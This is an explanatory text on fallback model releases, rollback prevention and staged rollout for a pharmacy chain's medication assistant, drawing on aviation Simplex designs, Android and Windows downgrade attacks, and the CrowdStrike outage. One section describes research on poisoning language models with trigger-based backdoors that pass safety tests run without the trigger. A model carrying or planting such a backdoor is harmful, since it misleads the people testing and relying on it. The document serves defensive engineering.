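Some faults get past every test, so the pharmacy chain needs a backup ready in case such a fault appears after an update. It can prepare a fallback checkpoint, a version of the model that the operator has chosen and tested in advance to replace the current one. The chain would deploy it as a complete release, with its own adapters, system prompt and classifiers. Engineers who build aircraft controls face the same problem, and they expect more from a backup than a history of working well.

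### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published an article on how to use software that is too complicated to verify, or prove that it always meets its requirements. In this approach, which engineers call the Simplex architecture, a controller with advanced features normally runs the machine, and a much simpler, verified controller takes over if the machine comes close to an unsafe state. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as having the safety of the simple controller and the features of the advanced one.

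*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. The fast one is too complicated to verify, but engineers have proved that the slow one always sorts correctly. A small verified program gives the fast one a time limit and lets it rearrange the items, but not add, change or delete any. If the fast program finishes in time and the items are in order, the system uses its result. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is always right whatever the fast program does.

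A controller's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say which command is correct. Simplex instead checks each command's consequences and rejects any command that might make the machine unstable. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, by then in use for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the second controller can handle while the sophisticated one is in control.

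Sha says engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible. To prevent corruption, *S3A* (2012) puts the simple controller and the switching logic on a separate chip, where malware on the main processor can't defeat them.

### Taking over in time

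The backup has to take over while it can still keep the system safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count a state as safe only if the controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If a wall is 10 metres ahead, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash, so its state is already unsafe. If the monitor and the brakes take half a second to react, the car travels another 10 metres, so the backup has to take over at least 35 metres from the wall.

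Engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance. In May 2016 an automatic system of this kind saved a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system levelled the wings and pulled up.

In 2017 the standards body ASTM published requirements for the method, mainly for unmanned aircraft, and it revised them in 2021. Under the revised *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an aircraft is protected only in conditions where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If the monitor works in fog but the recovery function needs a clear view, the aircraft is unprotected in fog. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, write in the paper *ASTM F3269* that the designer must then extend the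 protection or rule out flights in fog. They accept that a backup may perform less well than the main system, but it must be safe wherever the main system operates.

The same rule applies to the pharmacy's assistant. If release 42 answers questions in Spanish and nobody has tested release 41 in Spanish, the chain has no fallback for its Spanish-speaking customers.

### Samples instead of a proof

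The proof for a simple controller covers every state in the safe set, even untested ones, if the equations describe the machine accurately. Engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they replace the advanced controller.

No equation predicts what a language model will answer or what a parent will do with the answer. Nobody can test every question either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20 pieces. Testing therefore has to rely on samples, and from 3,000 safe answers with no failures we can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. In commercial aviation, as Hobbs and colleagues note, "extremely improbable" means a probability of one in a billion. Showing a rate that low through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

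The assistant's monitor is also less reliable than a braking monitor, which calculates a distance. The assistant uses a classifier to estimate whether a text is dangerous, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. The classifier also has to finish before the answer appears on the screen, because no fallback can undo a dose that a parent has already given.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for machines with learned components that engineers can't fully verify, but still uses a verified controller as the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) doesn't require a verified backup and instead checks the controllers' commands as the system runs. In one case study, neural networks provably kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks sometimes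 gave unsafe commands. Such checks are possible because software can calculate where an aircraft will go. The chain could similarly check a dose by recalculating it from the child's weight and the database, but it has no such calculation for advice on whether to call an ambulance.

### Seven guarantees

The chain can't prove that a fallback is safe, so it must include evidence against each way the fallback can fail. The seven guarantees below combine requirements from firmware, aviation and research on AI systems, but they are not an established standard.

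The fallback's files must be intact and authentic, so the loader runs its usual checks on every server's copy of the fallback as well as on the current release. If the file with release 41's adapter disappeared from one server and the loader didn't notice, the server would start with only the weights that releases 40 and 41 share. It would answer fluently but have the old dosage fault.

An update must not be able to alter the fallback or its keys. Engineers can test this by logging in to a spare server with the updater's account and trying to overwrite, delete and re-sign the fallback. Even an ordinary clean-up script could destroy it, for instance if release 42's updater deletes old adapters to free disk space. The fallback's manifest also needs its own signing key. If it shared a key with ordinary updates and someone stole that key, revoking it would make the chain's servers reject the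 fallback.

Evidence that the fallback behaves well must be dated and reflect present conditions. The chain should rerun its safety tests on the whole fallback release with the current prompts, database and tools, and include every attack discovered since the last test. The chain last tested release 41 before deploying it. If someone has since published a jailbreak that only release 42's new classifier blocks, customers could use it as soon as the chain rolls back.

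The fallback must include every mandatory safety patch. For each dangerous fault it finds, the chain should keep the questions that revealed it and put them all to the fallback. Release 40 fails this test because of its dosage fault, despite eleven months of use. Release 41 passes now but could fail later. If the chain finds next month that both Release 41 and the current release recommend an unsafe pair of medicines, and patches only the current release, rolling back to Release 41 will bring back the unsafe recommendation.

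The fallback also has to work with the data and interfaces that the newer release leaves behind. Suppose release 42 stores a child's weight as the number 44 and puts "pounds" in a new field. Release 41 doesn't read that field, so it treats the weight as 44 kilograms, and its dosage adapter can't correct the error because the model never receives the unit. A realistic test runs the fallback on a copy of the live data.

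In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded software modules for a simulated robot. Before activating a new version, they checked whether the system could still recover if that version failed. Although the system was designed for rollback, rollback succeeded in only 79.8 percent of the scenarios in which a module's behaviour drifted after activation.

A fallback must be able to take the full traffic within a stated time. Suppose each of the chain's 300 servers can hold 40 conversations at once with release 42, but only 30 with release 41, which uses slower serving software. Rolling back cuts total capacity from 12,000 conversations to 9,000, so an evening peak of 10,000 leaves 1,000 customers waiting. A test with a few engineers would miss this, so the chain has to put a full evening's load on release 41 and time the switch from the rollback order until the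 last server has changed over.

Finally, the fallback should have no more permissions than it needs. Testers can check this by using its account to try actions it should not be able to take, such as changing the medicines database. If an engineer gave release 41 permission to write to the database during a repair and never revoked it, an attacker who knew this could provoke a rollback to reach the weaker system.

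### Defects that two models share

A fallback can meet all seven guarantees and still fail on the same questions as the new model. If each model fails on 1 percent of questions and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent. If the fallback instead fails on half of the questions that the new model fails on, both fail on 0.5 percent, which is fifty times as many.

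The fallback's own failure rate is 1 percent in both cases, so testing it alone can't reveal the difference. The chain has to include a check for questions that both releases get wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the patched candidate for release 42 got 80 wrong, and release 41 got 40 of those 80 wrong. Release 41 failed on 10 percent of the whole set, so if the failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been eight.

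Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so on 97 percent of those questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87 percent, and both were wrong on about 22 percent of all the questions. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong options at random would agree only a third of the time. The high agreement rates suggest that the failures have common causes, though they don't measure how often both models fail. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, so a more accurate fallback won't necessarily make errors that are more independent of the deployed model's.

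Taking a majority vote among several models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on about 99.6 percent of questions.

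Engineers have had similar trouble with ordinary software that separate teams write to the same requirements. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) reports clear evidence that this approach improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor to reduce shared failures. For the pharmacy, a calculator that works out doses from a table probably shares fewer faults with release 42 than another language model does.

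Preparing several backups also divides the available effort among them. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides by Foo, presents a simple model from Sha's 2001 article in which a program of fixed complexity works with probability e^(−1/E), where E is the effort put into it. With E = 10, one program works 90.5 percent of the time. If that effort is split equally among three programs, each works 74.1 percent of the time, and a majority works 83.3 percent of the time, even if their failures are independent. The same reasoning suggests thoroughly testing one fallback in the chain before preparing others.

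### One poisoned source for several releases

Data poisoning could give a whole family of models the same flaw. An attacker plants documents in the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain trigger phrase, a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. One hundred had no reliable effect, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

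They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned data. The model complied with harmful requests that included the trigger but still refused those without it, so a safety test that didn't use the trigger would not have revealed the problem.

If the pharmacy's original weights contained a backdoor, releases 40 and 41 would both have it, because they share those weights. Release 42 was fine-tuned from the same weights and could have inherited it. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned models on clean data, a backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German faded only slowly. In that case, rolling back from release 42 to release 41 would not remove the backdoor.

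A smaller model from another company might not help either. The number of poisoned documents needed hardly depended on the model's size, so the same 250 web pages could affect both models if both companies had collected them. But the experiments only covered models with up to 13 billion weights, and they didn't measure how often anyone poisons real training data.

### Choosing among the candidates

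The chain has more options than its own old releases.

| Fallback | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release | Usually fits the current data and has most of the patches | Has a short record and may share the new release's defects |
| Older, well-tested release | Has a long record of real use | Lacks later patches and may misread newer data |
| Smaller separate model | May have fewer defects in common with the new release, and needs less hardware | Handles hard questions less well and needs its own safety tests |
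| Fixed rules | Engineers can check every case | Answer only a few kinds of question |
| Restricted mode | Keeps the unaffected functions running | Works only if the chain knows which functions the fault affects |
| Stopping | Prevents further wrong answers | Leaves every customer without help |

Fixed rules come closest to Sha's simple controller. The chain could offer a form on which a parent chooses a medicine and enters the child's weight and its unit. With 400 medicines and weights from 3 to 60 kilograms in steps of 0.1, there are 228,400 possible calculations, and a computer can check them all against the approved table in seconds. This check can't find mistakes in the table itself, and a parent who doesn't know what the child has swallowed can't use the form.

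Stopping a system is safe only if it can rest in a safe state. A car can usually pull over and park. Hobbs and colleagues explain that an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup may have to fly it in circles over a safe area.

Shutting down the pharmacy chain's assistant would cause a similar problem. Suppose the assistant handles a million conversations a day, or about 42,000 an hour, and one in 500 concerns an overdose. If the chain replaces it with a telephone number, 40 pharmacists who each take ten calls an hour can answer only 400 calls an hour. The 83 or so parents calling about an overdose each hour would compete for those lines with thousands of people who have routine questions. In a restricted mode, the assistant could keep answering the routine questions and send only the overdose cases to the pharmacists.

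Stopping can also leave a task half done. If an assistant transfers a prescription by cancelling it at one pharmacy and then creating it at another, a shutdown between the two steps leaves the patient without a prescription.

ASTM requires an aircraft with several recovery functions to have a priority scheme for choosing among them, such as picking the one with the lowest risk. The chain could start with release 41 and send overdose questions directly to pharmacists. If release 41 also failed, the chain would switch to the dose calculator, and if the calculator failed too, it would show only the telephone page. The order should depend on the fault. If the suspected fault is a backdoor in the original weights, the chain should skip release 41 and go straight to the calculator.

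### A qualification record for release 41

The chain should have qualified release 41 as a fallback before it deployed release 42. The record might have looked like this:

| Guarantee | Evidence | Retest when |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic files | The signature is valid and every file matches its hash on all 300 servers | A server starts |
| Protected storage and keys | The updater's account could not change, delete or re-sign the fallback | The updater or its permissions change |
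| Current behaviour | No dangerous answer to 3,000 varied overdose questions or 500 recent jailbreaks | 30 days have passed, or someone reports a new attack |
| Safety patches | The dosage adapter and classifier are present, and 500 questions about weights, with 20 runs each, produced no dangerous dose | The chain adds a mandatory patch |
| Compatibility | It reads 10,000 records from release 42 correctly, with a converter that supplies the missing unit | A data format or interface changes |
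| Capacity | All servers switched in 12 minutes, within the limit of 15, but they hold 9,000 conversations and the peak is 10,000 | Traffic grows or the serving software changes |
| Permissions | It can read the medicines database, and all 15 forbidden actions failed | A tool or account changes |

Release 41 fails on capacity, so the chain can approve it only on the condition that further customers get the dose calculator and the telephone number when 9,000 conversations are in progress. The record should state this condition, the date of each test and the hash of the manifest. An engineer and a pharmacist should both sign the record.

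The fallback's record should also list its ancestors and the questions that both the fallback and the current release get wrong. Releases 40, 41 and 42 all descend from the same original weights. Without the list of ancestors, someone handling an emergency at night may not realise that a fault in those weights rules out all three.

### Drills and retesting

A record becomes outdated even if nobody touches the fallback, because customers, data and attacks change. An unused fallback can also break unnoticed, as Windows' recovery environment did. The right intervals for retesting are a matter of judgement, but the chain could start with these:

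| When | Drill or test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every start | Check all hashes and ask a fixed question | Damaged or missing files |
| Every day | Put 200 recent customer questions to the fallback | A database or tool that no longer works with it |
| Every month | Repeat the full safety tests with new attacks | Behaviour that is no longer acceptable |
| Every three months | Serve live customers from 30 servers for an hour | Data that the test copies lacked |
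| Twice a year | Move all traffic to the fallback at the evening peak, with the normal update system switched off | Too little capacity, missing keys or unclear instructions |

Live drills expose customers to the fallback, so the chain should run them only while the record is up to date. Staff on duty should follow the written instructions without help from the engineers who wrote them, who may be asleep when a real fault appears. The chain should also practise returning to the current release, so that a drill doesn't cause an outage by leaving customers on the fallback.

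If release 41 fails a test or drill, the chain should withdraw its approval the same day and use the next fallback in priority order. It should hold back ordinary updates until release 41 passes again or another release qualifies. An urgent safety patch may still have to go ahead if the fault it removes is more dangerous than a few days with only the dose calculator as a backup.

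## Preventing a return to a version with known flaws

The pharmacy chain needs its servers to run an older release when a new one fails, but it also needs to be sure that nobody can restart an older release with a known flaw. Because the servers can't distinguish an engineer's request for release 40 from an attacker's, the chain has to decide in advance which old releases they will accept.

Android's documentation explains why attackers want old versions. Suppose an attacker finds a flaw that gives control of a phone only until the next restart. Before then, the attacker can install an older version of Android with a more serious flaw, restart the phone, and use that flaw to install malware that survives every later restart and can switch off updates. Version checks on downloaded metadata don't prevent this, because the attacker can bypass the updater and write the old version straight to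 storage. The phone therefore has to check the version every time it starts.

### Android's rollback index

Android's own system for this check is called Android Verified Boot. According to Android's manual for it, each signed image contains a rollback index, a number that the maker raises after fixing security flaws. The phone stores a minimum for this number. At each start, the bootloader rejects the image unless

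image's rollback index ≥ stored rollback index

A phone can keep several of these numbers, such as one for a partition that another company signs, and an image must pass the check for each one. If the stored values are [42, 101], the phone accepts an image with [43, 103] but rejects one with [43, 100].

The phone keeps these values in tamper-evident storage, so it can detect whether the operating system has altered them. Without this protection, an attacker could lower the minimum and then start an old image. If the phone detects tampering, reading the value should fail so that the bootloader doesn't use it.

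Unlike an ordinary version number, a rollback index can stay the same across several versions, and the check lets a phone move freely among versions that share an index. Older versions become unusable only when the maker raises the index and the phone raises its stored value. Android's build tools set the index to 0 if the maker doesn't choose one. If the maker never changes it, every image passes the check and the phone gets no protection.

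### When the stored value rises

Suppose a phone with two slots runs an image with indexes [42, 101] from slot A, and its stored values are the same. The updater writes an image with [43, 103] into slot B. If the bootloader raised the stored values to [43, 103] before trying slot B, and the new image then crashed, the phone would refuse to start the intact older system in slot A, because 42 is less than 43.

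Android therefore raises the stored values only to match a slot that the phone has marked as successful. The manual suggests having the bootloader do this when it starts such a slot, so the values rise at the first restart after the update has succeeded. Until then, which could be a month if nobody restarts the phone, an attacker or the owner can still start the old image.

This rule suits a system that goes back only when an update fails. For systems that also let people return to the previous version later, the manual's rule is to set the stored values as high as possible while still letting every bootable slot start. The bootloader does this by storing the lower of the slots' numbers in each position.

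| Position | Slot A | Slot B | Highest stored value that lets both start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42 | 43 | 42 |
| Second | 101 | 103 | 101 |

The stored values stay at [42, 101]. If the updater later replaces slot A with an image at [44, 103], they can rise to [43, 103].

This rule leaves slot A available to attackers, with every flaw that the maker fixed between the two images. The bootloader also has to verify all bootable slots at every start, which can slow startup. Android implemented the rule only in experimental code, which it has since deprecated.

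### Windows Downdate

In August 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, showed that Windows could be made to accept genuine but outdated components. His tool, Windows Downdate, took over the update process and replaced current components with older ones that had known flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Windows Update Flaws Allow Undetectable Downgrade Attacks*. Windows still reported that it was fully up to date.

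An administrator who checked the list of installed updates would have seen nothing wrong, because the list showed the updates Windows had installed, not the code the computer was actually running. The old components also let Leviev get around virtualization-based security, which keeps sensitive data isolated from the rest of Windows. One of the two flaws he found required administrator rights. The other required only an ordinary account, but the attacker had to trick an administrator into restoring the system, according to SecurityWeek's *More Details Shared on Windows Downgrade Attacks After Microsoft Rolls Out Mitigations*.

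Leviev had told Microsoft about the problem in February 2024, but the company had no complete fix when he presented his findings that August. Microsoft said it had to block a very large number of old files and test carefully to avoid breaking working computers. It released an optional block the same month and patched the second flaw in October. NVD's *CVE-2024-21302* (2024), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, dates the completed protections for the first flaw to July 8, 2025, about 17 months after Leviev's report.

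Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) describes two levels of protection. The default level blocks outdated files while Windows is running, but lets the computer start if its owner uninstalls the update. Administrators can add a stricter policy that is locked into the firmware. If someone removes that policy or replaces it with an older one, the computer will not start and shows no error message.

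Some newer versions of Windows also tie the keys for protected data to the version of the default policy. An attacker who rolls back both the policy and the files may get the computer to start, but can't decrypt the data. Microsoft lets users go back one update package without losing access, unless the administrator has applied the stricter policy. A remote service can also check a protected log of the start-up process and refuse to treat a computer as healthy if its policy is too old.

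The pharmacy chain could use both ideas by keeping its customer records encrypted until a server proves to a separate key service that it is running an allowed release. Someone who started release 40 on a stolen server could then run the model but not read the customer records.

### What revocation costs

Revocation withdraws trust from software that still has a valid signature. It must be done deliberately, because old programs often still run after their certificates expire.

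*Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026), from the security company ESET, reports the discovery of 11 old shims, small programs that Microsoft had signed so that Linux and other software could start on computers with Secure Boot. The shims had known flaws or would start other programs that had them. An attacker could copy one onto a computer that had never used the product it came from. ESET reported the shims in February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on June 9. According to Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI Secure* (2026), the certificate they were signed under has since expired, but a computer still accepts a program signed under it if the certificate is on the computer's accepted list and the program's hash is not on its revoked list.

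An operator can revoke individual files or whole ranges of versions, a distinction that ESET's Martin Smolár draws in TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight*. An operator can block a file by its hash only if somebody knows that the file exists. A minimum version also blocks forgotten old files, but it works only if the checking program supports minimum versions. The 11 shims predated Secure Boot's version checks for later boot programs, so they didn't perform those checks. The pharmacy chain would have the same problem with an early loader that never compares a release with the minimum, and would have to revoke that loader too.

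Microsoft is using both methods on the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows, after malware called BlackLotus exploited a way around Secure Boot. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) explains that the company first tried to list the vulnerable boot managers one by one, then decided to revoke the 2011 certificate that had signed all of them. Newer boot managers also contain a Secure Version Number. Before starting Windows, each compares its number with one in the firmware and stops if its own is lower. Boot managers that predate this feature don't make the comparison, so Microsoft has to revoke the certificate as well.

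Revoking the certificate can also disable old recovery drives, and people have to update their drives again each time the Secure Version Number rises. While Secure Boot is on, nobody can undo the revocation, even by reformatting the disk. Some computers have firmware that can't process the change, and some virtual machines failed to start after it. Microsoft tells administrators to test one device of each type and update their recovery drives before revoking anything.

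Because of these risks, Microsoft has left the revocation off by default, and in August 2026 it still had no date for making it compulsory. Delay also leaves computers open to attack. IT-Administrator's *BitLocker-Bypass trotz Patch* (2026) reports that researchers at the French company Intrinsec opened the encrypted disk of a fully patched Windows computer by starting an old boot manager. The method required physical access and worked because the computer still trusted the 2011 certificate.

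### A minimum for the medication assistant

The chain's loader can apply Android's rule. Each manifest would include a security version, and each server would store the minimum allowed security version in tamper-evident storage. The chain would give a release a new security version, equal to its release number, only if the release fixes a dangerous flaw. Release 42 fixes no known flaw in release 41, so it would keep security version 41.

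| Stage | Minimum allowed version | Releases that can run |
|---|---|---|
| Release 41 is on trial | 40 | 40 and 41 |
| The chain confirms release 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Release 42 is on trial | 41 | 41 and 42 |
| The chain confirms release 42 | 41 | 41 and 42 |

If the chain raised the minimum with every release, confirming release 42 would disable its own fallback.

The chain can't confirm a release as soon as it starts, as a phone might, because a harmful side effect of the patch in release 41 might take weeks to appear. The chain would want release 40 available during that time. But during the trial, an attacker can start release 40, and so can the loader if release 41 fails to start three times. The chain could limit this risk by blocking dosage questions whenever release 40 runs.

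A known flaw is harder to define in a language model than in ordinary software, where a programmer can often fix a bug completely. A patch may only reduce a model's dangerous answers from one in 1,000 questions to one in 50,000, and people keep finding new jailbreaks for old models. If an operator raised the minimum allowed version after every discovery, it would soon have no older release to return to. It needs a written threshold for raising the minimum, such as any flaw that would have stopped it from deploying the release in the first place.

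The minimum protects only machines that check it. If the chain had published release 40's weights, anyone with a copy could run them on their own computer.

### When no existing release may run

Suppose the chain has confirmed release 41 and withdrawn release 42 over its answers about overdoses. A pharmacist then discovers that the adapter in release 41 unintentionally stops the assistant from asking whether a child has already had a dose that day. Release 40 does ask, but it is below the minimum. To block release 41 too, the chain raises the minimum to 43, the security version of its next repaired release. Android would wait for a successful replacement before raising the value, so as to preserve a usable older version, but the chain has no usable older version to preserve. Until a repaired release is ready, customers get the dose calculator and the telephone number.

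| Option | Time needed | What customers get | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a new patch to release 40 | Hours to build, days to test | Nearly the full service | The patch has faults of its own |
| Restricted mode | Hours, or minutes if the chain has prepared it | Everything except dosage advice | Some dosage questions get through |
| Authorised exception for release 40 | Minutes, if the procedure exists | The full service, or part of it | The old dosage fault returns |

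The engineers could patch release 40 by adding the classifier from release 41 without the adapter, but this would catch only some of the wrong doses, because the classifier blocks only doses above the limit in the database. If the limit for a medicine is 400 milligrams, the classifier blocks the wrong dose of 440 milligrams for a child who weighs 44 pounds. But a child who weighs 22 pounds (10 kilograms) should get 100 milligrams, and the classifier would not block the wrong dose of 220. The engineers could add a small program that converts pounds to kilograms before the model reads the question. They would need to test it on questions in which parents write "3 stone" or give no unit.

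The result is a new release, with its own manifest and security version 43, even though it uses the weights of release 40. The eleven months of experience were with those weights without the converter, so the chain has to run its full safety tests again. If it had done this work when it discovered the dosage fault, it would have had a second approved fallback with a different patch from release 41.

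Restricted mode could use release 41 with a filter that sends every dosage question to the calculator or a pharmacist. This combination also needs a new manifest with security version 43, because the minimum applies to the whole release. The chain has to test whether the filter recognises indirect questions, such as "Is one spoonful enough for a toddler?"

An authorised exception lets a server run a blocked release for a limited time. Phones and computers already allow similar exceptions. The owner of an Android phone can unlock it and run an image with a low rollback index, but must confirm this in person, and the phone erases all user data. Microsoft's narrower exception allows going back one update package and keeps the data.

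The chain's exception would be a small signed file that the loader checks with a separate key. It should contain:

- the hash of the manifest for release 40, so that it permits no other old release;
- the servers and users it covers;
- an expiry time and a number that each server accepts only once;
- signatures from an engineer and a pharmacist.

The stored minimum should stay unchanged. If the staff lowered it to 40, every release from 40 upward could run, and someone would have to remember to raise it again. The loader also has to stop release 40 when the exception expires. If it checked only at start-up, the release could keep running until the next restart. As with expiring metadata, the server needs a clock or timer that an attacker can't turn back.

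A time limit on an exception reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it. Suppose 2 percent of the assistant's million daily conversations concern a child's dose, the parent gives the weight in pounds in 30 percent of those, and release 40 misreads one such weight in 100. A one-day exception would then lead to 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 60 wrong doses. The chain should therefore refuse an exception for the public and start with restricted mode while it tests the patched release. It might allow release 40 for its own pharmacists, who would work out each dose themselves. An exception limited to certain users is easier to justify for a flaw that only an attacker would exploit, because the chain can keep attackers out by restricting access.

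### Restoring old data in protected hardware

Restoring old data to a current program can be as dangerous as restoring old software. A privacy budget is one example. Differential privacy adds random noise to published results about a group of people, so that the results reveal very little about whether any one person's record was included. Each result reveals a little more, so the system has a fixed budget and rejects further requests once it is used up.

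Some systems do these calculations in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps data secret even from whoever controls the server. Between uses, the environment encrypts its data and saves it on the server's ordinary disk. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker who controls the server can give the environment an older encrypted file. The file is genuine and decrypts correctly, but it predates the last request, so the system treats the budget it spent on that request as still available. The attacker can then repeat the request and average the answers to reduce the noise. If the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 answers with independent noise has a standard deviation of 1.

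A separate store that the attacker can't roll back, such as a security chip, can hold a tag that identifies the latest file. ElephantDP, an earlier defence, performs the calculation, updates the tag, and only then releases the result. An attacker can stop the program just before the update and rerun it as often as they like. They never see a result, but they can measure how long each calculation takes, and the time can reveal something about the data. In a simplified test by Kirschte and colleagues with tiny datasets, timing alone identified the presence of an extra record in 29 percent of cases, with a false alarm rate of 0.2 percent.

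MammothDP changes the tag before the calculation begins. The new tag is a hash of the previous tag and the new input, so it depends on the whole sequence of inputs. If the program crashes partway through, the saved file no longer matches the tag, which could lock the system permanently. The recovery routine therefore lets the program repeat only the last input, using the same random numbers as before so that an attacker gets no fresh noise to average out.

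Android raises its stored value after an update succeeds, because a failed update must leave the phone with a version it can start. MammothDP has to act earlier, because even an unfinished calculation can reveal information. Kirschte and colleagues built it for models made of decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, but any system that restores saved data can have the same problem.

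If the pharmacy chain rolled back by restoring last month's copy of a server's entire disk, it could bring back customer records it has since deleted, permissions it has withdrawn and an exception it has already used. If the minimum allowed version were stored on that disk, it would also return to its old value. The chain has to keep the minimum version, the revocation list and the record of used exceptions where a rollback doesn't change them. It also has to reapply the deletions and permission changes made since the copy before the restored server takes any customers.

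## Releasing in stages and deciding when to roll back

The pharmacy chain now has a tested fallback and a rule about which old releases its servers may run, but neither helps until somebody notices that a new release is faulty. Tests miss some faults, so the chain should let a few customers use the release first and decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback.

Suppose the candidate, the patched version of release 42, has passed its tests. Release 41 is serving all customers and handles a million conversations a day.

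### Shadow testing

In a shadow test, the candidate receives copies of customers' questions while release 41 continues to answer them. Customers never see the candidate's answers. Engineers compare the two sets of answers and send the important differences to the pharmacists.

The candidate must not be able to act on what it reads, because if both releases transferred the same prescription, the patient could end up with two. The chain should give the candidate read-only access and simulate any tool that changes a record. Each copied conversation takes extra computing power and puts a customer's health data into a second system, which needs the same privacy protection as the first. As with a replay of old conversations, the test becomes less realistic after the first message.

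In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin and colleagues measured how much shadow testing adds for a simulated robot arm. They ran each new version of a skill, such as grasping, in an isolated test and then in shadow alongside the active version. The isolated test found 60 percent of the regressions they detected, and the shadow test found the other 40 percent. One kind of fault, in which the robot kept retrying a movement, appeared only in the shadow test. The researchers planted the faults, so the proportions may differ for faults that arise by accident.

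### A small first group

After a clean shadow test, the chain can release the candidate to a small share of customers, which engineers call a canary. If nothing goes wrong during a waiting period, the chain widens the release in steps.

AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* explains how one commercial service releases a model in stages. The service starts a second set of servers with the new model while the old set keeps running. In canary mode, it moves a small portion of the traffic to the new servers, monitors them for a "baking period", and then moves the rest. In linear mode, it moves the traffic in several equal steps. The operator chooses alarms in advance, and the service can roll back automatically if one goes off. If none does, the service shuts down the old servers, so an operator who wants to be able to roll back quickly after that has to keep a fallback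 ready elsewhere.

The guide gives slow responses and high error rates as examples of what a bad update can cause. A release could lead to a parent getting false reassurance about an overdose without slowing responses or raising error rates, so the chain has to add its own measures of whether the answers are safe.

The chain should choose the first group at random. Volunteers and employees may not ask the same questions as worried parents, and a single shop may have no Spanish-speaking customers. Each customer should stay on one release for a whole conversation, or the staff won't know which release caused a complaint.

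### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel and loads early in the start-up process. In July 2024 the company had two ways of updating Falcon. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files of detection rules without staging them, and customers could not delay these files.

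CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a version of the program released that February. That version introduced a new type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because a rule can contain a wildcard, which matches any value, and every automated test case had a wildcard in the 21st field. The first four rules sent to customers, in March and April, did not use the 21st field either, and they worked.

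On July 19 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release was written as if Falcon supplied 21 values, so it approved the rule. On customers' computers, Falcon looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed. Because this code ran in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

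According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company had relied on a stress test in March, its checking program, and the success of the earlier rules. But the success of those rules was not evidence about a field they had never used.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the file had affected 8.5 million devices, an average of about 109,000 a minute.

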